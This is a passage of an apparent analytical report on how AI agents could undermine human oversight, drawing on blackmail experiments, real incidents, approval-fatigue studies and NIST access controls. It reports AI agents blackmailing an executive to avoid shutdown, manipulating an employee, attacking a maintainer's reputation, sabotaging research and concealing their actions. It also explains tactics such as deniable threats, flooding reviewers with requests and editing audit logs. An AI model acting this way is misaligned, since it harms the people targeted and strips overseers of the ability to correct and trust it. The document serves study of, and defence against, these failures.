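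In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient. Two of the company's leaders looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and brought in a lawyer for LaMDA. He said the chatbot had asked him to find one (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and had fired him by the end of July (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*).

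Nothing suggests that LaMDA was trying to win Lemoine over. It was a language model that produced plausible replies and adapted to whoever was typing. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it didn't. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like one, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. The same explanation would account for his own conversations, in which his questions shaped the answers that influenced him. This wasn't persuasion by the standard definition, which requires intent. The taxonomy of Dassanayake and colleagues describes attempts by a misaligned system, so it doesn't cover this case either.

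Lemoine's background may have made him unusually receptive. He was an ordained mystic Christian priest, and he told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only then tried to prove it by experiment. But he had also studied computer science and helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from AI systems, so he knew far more about the technology than most people. According to a note later added to Prater's article, many others have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious.

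The conversations had much less effect on people who only read them. Lemoine published a transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), that combined several sessions and edited some of the questions but none of LaMDA's replies. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics work who greatly admired Lemoine, read a shorter version of his document and saw a computer program. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers rejected his claim almost unanimously. Before Lemoine lost access to his account, he asked a mailing list of 200 colleagues to take good care of LaMDA while he was away, but nobody answered.

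Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, was also moved by talking to LaMDA. As Tiku reports, he had written in the Economist that "I increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent." He still judged that the evidence didn't show sentience, and was one of the two leaders who rejected Lemoine's claim. Lemoine had to put his claim to other people, but an overseer who can widen an agent's permissions without anyone else's approval has no such check.

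## Threats and pressure against particular people

Coercion can work on overseers who know that the agent's request is wrong, because it threatens them with harm if they refuse. Blake Lemoine, by contrast, acted on something he had come to believe. The taxonomy of Dassanayake and colleagues counts coercion as an incentive.

To coerce someone, an agent needs information about them, a way to reach them and something to threaten them with. An agent that handles a company's email and chat has the first two, but little of what it reads would be useful for threatening anyone. It could instead threaten to spread a false accusation, which requires only a name and somewhere to publish. The person also has to believe that the agent will carry out the threat if they refuse and drop it if they give in.

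Someone under threat will also find it harder to ask a colleague for help, because explaining the threat may mean revealing the secret behind it.

### The Summit Bridge experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported an experiment in which a model had a reason to blackmail an executive and the information to do it. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer as "Alex", an agent that oversaw email at the fictional company Summit Bridge. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. In the inbox, it found that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, would shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook. Another email thread showed that Johnson was having an extramarital affair.

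The model listed five options, including accepting the shutdown, and chose to write to Johnson. Its email alluded to "personal considerations" without mentioning the affair and warned that the next seven minutes would determine whether they handled the matter professionally. According to the model's written reasoning, hinting at the affair would let it deny having made a threat.

Anthropic then ran a text version of the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In one condition, the model had a goal that clashed with the company's new direction, and its replacement would have the opposite goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model attempted blackmail.

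| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
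| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so finding a secret wasn't enough to prompt a threat. Models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

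In some runs, models harmed Johnson without offering him a deal, so counting only blackmail attempts would miss these attacks. In one run, Sonnet 3.6 told his wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated security alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company, reasoning that he could lose his credibility and perhaps his job as a result.

The 84% blackmail rate in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 comes from a different test from the figures in the table. In the *System Card*'s scenario, as quoted in Willison's weblog post *Agentic Misalignment*, the person having the affair was an engineer responsible for replacing the model. The rates aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the model became more or less inclined to blackmail.

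### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

An obvious objection is that Anthropic built the scenario to produce blackmail. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts until Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 were more likely to misbehave. They also closed off alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that any successor would agree with Johnson. Anthropic concedes that putting so many important facts side by side may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because details in a story are normally there for a reason.

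Anthropic replies that leaving only one harmful way out made the behaviour easier to count and compare. Models from other companies also blackmailed at high rates, although the researchers had not tuned the prompts for them. Anthropic accepts that models generally preferred ethical routes when they had any, but argues that unlikely situations will arise more often as agents do more work. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the percentages are still not estimates of how often an agent at work would threaten someone. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people", which a typical working day would not have provided.

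Another objection is that the models may have suspected a test. Anthropic ran the scenario 500 more times with Opus 4, asking it to consider first whether the situation was real. The model classified the situation as real in 21.4% of runs and as a test in 64.8%, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. Anthropic suggests that its main results might therefore understate the danger in more realistic settings.

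That may be so, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated view is weak evidence of what it believes. A single line of reasoning might also lead a model both to treat the scenario as real and to make the threat. Across all 500 runs, the blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the undecided runs. That is far below the rates in the table, so just raising the question made Opus 4 behave much better. An employer couldn't rely on this for long, because it seems to work by making the model suspect a test, and an agent surrounded by real work has less reason to suspect one.

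### Training that reduced the behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Acting as an agent with control of an inbox was therefore unfamiliar to the model, and the researchers think it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

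The researchers tried several remedies and measured most of them by the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

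A different set of examples worked at least as well with much less text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself was never tempted. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

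Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the test score without improving behaviour in a broader automated audit. The lower score would reassure a developer even though the model had changed little. The researchers advise against relying on such training for a problem this broad.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The blackmail scenario has also been public since June 2025, so descriptions of it may be in newer models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training predated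 the scenario's publication.

There is direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was low partly because the model suspected a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%.

### Pressure without blackmail

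Lynch and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, searched for new failures in more than a dozen newer models from six developers. They found four kinds, none of which involved blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In the first three, agents covertly interfered with research they objected to, helped a user hide fraud, or deliberately mislabelled another model's behaviour. In the fourth, an agent steered a junior employee into disclosing confidential information.

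Of these cases, the junior employee's is the closest to an agent pressuring its overseers. Claude Opus 4.5 played "Atlas", an assistant to a fictional alignment team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to overstate a new model's resistance to misuse. It raised the concern with the team and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. After the model's release, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

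Atlas then considered which colleagues might act for it. In its private reasoning, it described Jenny, a junior researcher, as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her evidence and told her the link to it might soon disappear and that researchers elsewhere were praising the misleading result. It also warned her of the risk to her job and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. When she decided to post a question in a channel shared with other companies, Atlas helped her make the question sound innocent.

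Atlas never threatened Jenny, and its concern about safety was justified within the story. But it had judged how afraid she was and how willing to act, then kept giving her reasons to do what it could not do itself. An agent with a worse cause could use the same approach. Another model played Jenny, so the case doesn't show how a real employee would respond. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to measure how often this behavior occurred, though they also saw it in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

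In a shorter case, an agent did write a threat, but for a person who wanted it. A fictional board member asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help win a colleague's vote, then asked for confidential material about the colleague. The agent found a restricted personnel note about an undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It drafted a message that anyone but the colleague would read as a remark about teamwork, and called it "entirely deniable". A monitor that hadn't seen the personnel note would probably find nothing wrong with the message. An employee who resented a safety review could ask an agent for the same kind of help.

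Lynch and colleagues warn against treating their results as typical, because they looked for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but they accept that it may have suspected one without saying so.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking a reviewer, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the attack the next day in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and investigated it in later posts.

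The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It had submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. He later explained that the maintainers had also set this task aside as practice for new programmers.

The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite. It searched the wider internet for personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". It speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition from AI, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post about the dispute, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among the things it had learned.

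Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, though it was not blackmail, because the agent attacked first and made no offer to hold back if he gave in. Public shaming can pressure a reviewer even after the decision, and it warns other reviewers that they might be shamed too if they refuse.

Shambaugh didn't give in, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. This is a rough estimate from the person attacked, but it suggests that a post attacking someone can do some damage even when it doesn't change the decision.

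The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and answer comments without asking. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running.

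The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh noticed that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

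He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI. Activity records on The Shamblog show that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity, day and night. This is good evidence that an agent was at work, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time, and the only evidence against this is the operator's own statement.

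Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack makes little difference to the danger, since an agent willing to follow such an order would let one person harass thousands. He is right about the danger to reviewers. But the distinction matters a great deal for judging whether agents are inclined to attack people who obstruct them, and this case can't settle that question. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear whose safety training failed.

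### A reviewer under pressure during a test

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported evidence of an agent pressuring a reviewer on its own initiative. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's figures, quoted by Cyber Daily. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

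Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a case in which Mythos 5 looked into the people who run an open-source project, invented several online personas, and then pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

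The institute set the task and investigated the runs itself, so there is much less doubt here than in the matplotlib case that the agent acted on its own. The 10 runs are still a poor guide to ordinary work because the conditions were unusually permissive. The published accounts include deception and pressure but no threat to expose or punish the maintainer, so a test for blackmail alone would have missed this behaviour.

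### Overseers inside a developer

Shambaugh was in much the same position as an overseer who reviews an agent's code. He could refuse the agent's work, and the agent had his name and could read years of his decisions. Some overseers have more power than he did, because they can restrict an agent or recommend retiring the model. Johnson became a target in the Summit Bridge experiment because of this power.

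An agent inside a developer might also read private messages containing the kind of thing Shambaugh would never have posted in public. But the developer can restrict where its agents publish and stop them, whereas Shambaugh could only ask a stranger to switch the agent off.

Agents can find material about a reviewer and turn it into an attack. No one knows whether a threat from an agent would make an overseer give in, because Johnson was fictional and both real maintainers refused. Neither real case seems to have involved a damaging secret, and Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already used coding agents and had removed his personal details from data brokers' databases.

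No public record describes an agent threatening a member of its own developer's staff. In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no real cases of this type of misbehaviour at any company. The wider record is also thin, and in November 2026 Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. But incidents inside a company may never become public, and a victim of successful blackmail has a strong reason to keep quiet.

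Anthropic recommends comparing what an agent can read with what the people it deals with need to know, which would keep a personnel file away from an agent that has no use for it. It also recommends requiring human approval for actions that can't be undone. A company could give threatened staff someone to tell in confidence and promise not to punish them for whatever the agent had found. Johnson was worth blackmailing because he could cancel the shutdown by himself, so a threat would also achieve less if no single person could grant what the agent wanted.

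## Overload and dependence: how oversight weakens without an attack

An overseer can approve a harmful change simply because she has too much to read, even if no agent has threatened, deceived or tried to persuade her. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for blackmail or manipulation of staff, because some of it comes from people doing real work.

Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when they have the time and information to judge it. Dependence means that people can't check the work without AI help, because there is too much work or it is too hard to follow.

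Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a change to the logging software is safe. A tired reviewer approves the change because it is the eightieth request of the day. A deferential reviewer sees a line that worries him but decides the agent must know better. A dependent reviewer is alert and suspicious, but the change is 40,000 lines long, so she asks another agent to read it. Fewer requests would help the tired reviewer but do little for the others. The deferential reviewer might do better if he had to write down his own view before seeing the agent's. The dependent reviewer needs either less to check or a checker she has good reason to trust.

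### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The workforce study that Wilmers and colleagues published on 16 October 2026 gives the most detailed public figures on how far agents' output has outgrown the attention people can give it. By August, agents that Anthropic's employees personally directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR.

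According to the same summary, the researchers counted the time agents spent generating text or using tools, including helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of staff by a 40-hour week. If people at Anthropic work 60 hours, the ratio falls to four to one. But the count leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, as 华尔街见闻 notes, so it understates the total.

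For about 80% of the time in these sessions, an agent was waiting for a person. A waiting agent does no harm, and Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Staff may still feel pressure to respond. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee who described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". Someone with six agents waiting has a reason to answer quickly rather than read carefully.

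The study also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read without sleeping would get through about 40% of the agent output. Engineers don't need to read all of it, just as a manager doesn't need to read every draft a colleague throws away, and automated tests can check some of the code that no one reads. But the estimate assumes 250 words a minute, which is normal for prose but much too fast for finding subtle faults in code. Most of the engineers' agent output must therefore go unread, though the estimate doesn't measure how much of the unread part mattered.

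Employees have responded with "meta-work" (the study's term), such as building dashboards, writing standing instructions and having one agent review another. Meta-work rose from 10% of their Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. One employee set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. This is a big change from Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, in which people typically said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work and actively supervised the rest.

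Outsiders can't reproduce any of this, because Anthropic published only totals and charts. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of agents from that of growth. The researchers tried to separate them by comparing 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet, but the engineers weren't assigned at random.

One result suggests that overload hasn't let bad work through. The researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both at about the same rate over the next 90 days. This is reassuring about noticeable faults, such as crashes. But this measure counts faulty code as good if everyone misses the fault, and people are more likely to miss a weakened safeguard than a crash.

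### Clicking "approve"

A coding agent may ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them for approval. But a plan is a single decision about something they care about, while permission requests can come by the hundred. Many people stop answering the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

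To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

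That decline looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check. An engineer protecting her own company's systems would presumably do better at first, but she would also have to answer such requests every day for months.

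Some requests don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 cases the user had set the software to approve everything, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it gave a command without saying what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

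One experiment suggests that asking fatigued overseers for approval less often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, others had a model decide, and the rest wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

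People's own rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead under them, compared with 46% when the model decided and 40% when people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs and so can't say which feature caused the difference. One guess is that people who have written rules feel protected and look less closely.

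*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A guard that sends a human reviewer 500 of an agent's actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine cases use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. The paper tests this with a model of a reviewer who tires and used no human subjects, so it can show how sending more actions for review could weaken oversight, but not at what volume this would begin for real people.

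A history of approvals is also easy to misread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving. If a developer treats repeated approval as a sign of trust and widens the agent's permissions, an exhausted team will end up with the least restricted agents. Refusing can also add to the overseer's work, because agents look for another route after a refusal, and that can mean another request.

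### Deferring to the machine

Fatigue and automation bias both lead overseers to click "approve", so they are hard to tell apart in records of ordinary work. They are easier to distinguish when the workload is light. The students tested by Jones and colleagues had only five questions to answer, so tiredness doesn't explain why nearly all of them deferred to an adviser that had been right before.

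Deferring to an agent is often sensible. If the agent is right 99 times out of 100 on some kind of question and the reviewer 90 times, a reviewer who always overrides the agent when they disagree will introduce more errors than she corrects. Deference becomes a bias when she ignores evidence she has, or relies on the agent's record in an area that the record doesn't cover.

Bias and overload may also make each other worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, proposes that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, and that those who watch an agent's output as it works read its requests less closely. Both are hypotheses for later studies to test. If the second is right, a company that adds live monitoring could lose some of the benefit because its developers would review approval requests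 less carefully.

### Investigators who could not read the evidence

Overload can also affect specialists. The three people who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face studied such behaviour for a living, but they had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. At the workforce study's reading speed, a transcript of two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes 100 hours to read.

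The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable" and says the investigators had to defer to them to a substantial extent. The agents' work was hard to check because they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often difficult to follow and often failed to point out the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

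The way the agents described what they read is more worrying for oversight. The agent that summarised the malicious code change, which had a misleading description, didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to look again, it suggested that the summary may have overstated how serious the episode was, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that either agent was lying. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

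GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model that had taken part to explain what had happened. METR could not rule out that it misled them, though Ajeya Cotra told Axios that they don't believe it did. Their finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people also deserves some caution, because METR warns that the summaries they relied on may describe deceptive behaviour too charitably.

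This case is extreme. The investigators had an enormous volume of material and little time, and they adjusted their instructions as they went to get better results. But they were outsiders who could publish their doubts at length. A safety team that relies on the same kind of summary every week may have no occasion to write such a list of limitations.

### What a busy overseer gives an agent

An agent that writes the summary of a change chooses what to tell the reviewer. If she has time to read the whole change, she can find what the summary left out. If she has time only for the summary, the agent can steer her decision without saying anything false, and a colleague who reads only the same summary will miss the same information.

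Overload makes each method of influence easier. An agent wouldn't need to know a reviewer's character or win an argument with her. It would gain a good deal just by asking after she had dealt with fifty other requests, when Anthropic's testers were less than a third as likely to refuse. The researchers planted the command in that experiment, so no agent chose when to ask, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats deliberately flooding a human reviewer as an established form of attack.

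When agents present every request as urgent, an obvious fix is to have them rank their own requests or have another agent sort them. This shortens the overseer's list, but it can weaken oversight further because the overseer no longer sees the requests at the bottom. Even an agent with no hidden aims could rank an important request too low by misjudging its importance.

### When AI help strengthens oversight

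Refusing AI help wouldn't restore careful human reading, because people would still have the same amount to read. With AI help, three people worked out how about 1,200 agents had organised themselves, and METR says that a comparable investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without it. In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and didn't get worse as sessions grew longer.

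The check also runs by default on Claude Code inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic, it stopped an agent from putting an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. It also stopped a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A person might have caught either action, but people's record of clicking "approve" gives reason to doubt it.

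A second checker helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If an agent's own review and a second checker each miss 10% of the agent's faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second checker is a copy with exactly the same blind spots, 10% still do. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this for people and its automated check. The check blocked 937 dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers refused 137 of the blocked commands (15%) but only 6 of those let through (5%). So people and the check tended to miss the same commands, and using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to just under 90%.

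The 89% comes from commands that people planted, so it is much weaker evidence about an agent that shares a fault with the model checking it. Apollo Research also tested the check with artificial attacks written to get past it, and it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, it missed 7%. A checker that reads only the agent's account of its work can't see what the account leaves out, so better checkers look at the command, the changed files or the access records themselves.

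People also need a way to verify the checker's work without redoing all of it. The METR investigators couldn't read every transcript, so they tested particular results. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, to find out whether their data were nearly complete. They also compared their estimates of when agents acted with 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Checks like these work well for facts that someone can look up, but badly for judgements such as whether an agent meant to deceive, which is where the investigators felt least sure of their AI help.

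*Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that automating oversight could relieve some of the pressure, but that it is unclear whether this will be enough and data on the question are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. These figures would be more useful if they included the share of planted faults that people and checkers catch, because a count of reviewed actions would include rushed reviews.

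Meanwhile, a company can direct its people's attention to where they seem to use it best. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, banning some outright, and making mistakes reversible so that reviewers don't have to catch everything beforehand. Reversal won't recover a leaked file or a test that an agent has already read about, so there is a strong case for having a rested person review those decisions. Users who approve nearly every command still reject two plans in five, which suggests that people can exercise judgement when the questions are worth asking and there aren't too many.

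## Separating agents' permissions from oversight staff and systems

Even a rested reviewer with only a few requests to judge can go wrong if the agent under review can edit the log she checks. A company can prevent this by restricting what its agents may do, without first guessing their motives. Security engineers worked out the main principles long before AI agents existed. A standard American statement of them is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that US federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt voluntarily.

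### Least privilege, separation of duties and protected records

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls* explains that NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, covers programs acting for users as well as the users themselves. The control therefore applies to AI agents as written. Its stricter provisions require organisations to log every use of a privileged function and prevent ordinary users from performing such functions. *AC-6 Least Privilege* reproduces NIST's examples of these functions, which include disabling or altering a security control, so a coding agent that can switch off its own monitor has a power that NIST would deny to most employees.

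Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can carry it out and also approve or conceal it. NIST's control, AC-5, is meant to ensure that a wrongdoer would need an accomplice. One of its examples, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, is that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. Someone who did both could give herself access to a file, read it and erase the evidence.

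NIST's control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised reading, alteration and deletion. Stricter versions require keeping the records on a physically separate system, having two people approve a deletion, or letting only a few administrators manage the logging. NIST limits the administrators because people whose own actions are logged might stop the logging or change the records.

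These controls are based on the assumption that two accounts usually belong to two people. AC-5 divides duties among "different individuals or roles". Two copies of one model could satisfy that wording even though they share the same faults.

NIST has begun to consider agents specifically. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation. It asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Identifying an agent means knowing which one it is, authenticating it means checking that it really is that one, and authorising it means deciding what it may do. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of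 AI security* reports that the project would try out existing commercial products and produce a practical guide. The NIST paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as its co-author Galluzzo (2026) reported in November in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Until there is a guide, developers have to work from the general controls.

Applied to an AI developer, the controls suggest that agents should not have their users' credentials, data about the people who oversee them, write access to oversight systems, or any part in deciding on their own release.

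### An identity separate from the user's

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use its owner's login. The agent can then access everything its owner can, the logs record its actions under the owner's name, and the company can't block the agent without blocking the owner too. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it a few of the owner's permissions, revoke them when the task ends, and later tell which actions were the agent's.

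A shared login is most dangerous when its owner is an overseer. An agent working for a safety researcher could use the researcher's login to open next week's test plans. An agent with access to a reviewer's login could submit changes under its own name and approve them as the reviewer, and the log would show a proper human review.

While replaying some earlier internal work to test new safeguards, OpenAI found that an agent had noticed a missing computing resource and started logging in to other machines without a good reason. Permissions based on the user blocked its attempts to get into other employees' machines, but it got into others that belonged to its owner. OpenAI's monitoring missed the incident, which the company judged low in severity. Permissions based on the task would have kept the agent out of its owner's other machines as well.

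Agents that inherit their users' permissions also inherit any excess, so a company that gives its staff broad access gives those agents broad access too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* summarises a Reuters investigation from November 2026 in which five sources described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools at OpenAI. Some of the alerts dated from before ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects sensitive systems.

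A separate identity doesn't limit how much access the agent's account has, and the account can collect permissions over the years, as an employee can. The agent can also still ask its owner to act on its behalf. Separate accounts help investigators in that case, because a log of the owner running an unusual command on the agent's advice is easier to interpret when the two don't share a name.

The main drawbacks are administrative work and interruptions. A company may have thousands of agents that each exist for an hour, and a person or system has to decide what each may open. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to a mode with no enforced limits. If a company makes separate accounts too inconvenient,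 staff may share their own passwords with agents.

OpenAI has adopted this separation at least in part. In an article about persistent agents, it lists agent identity among its protections, along with sandboxes and control services it treats as trusted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone is using them) in its research systems.

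### Data about oversight staff

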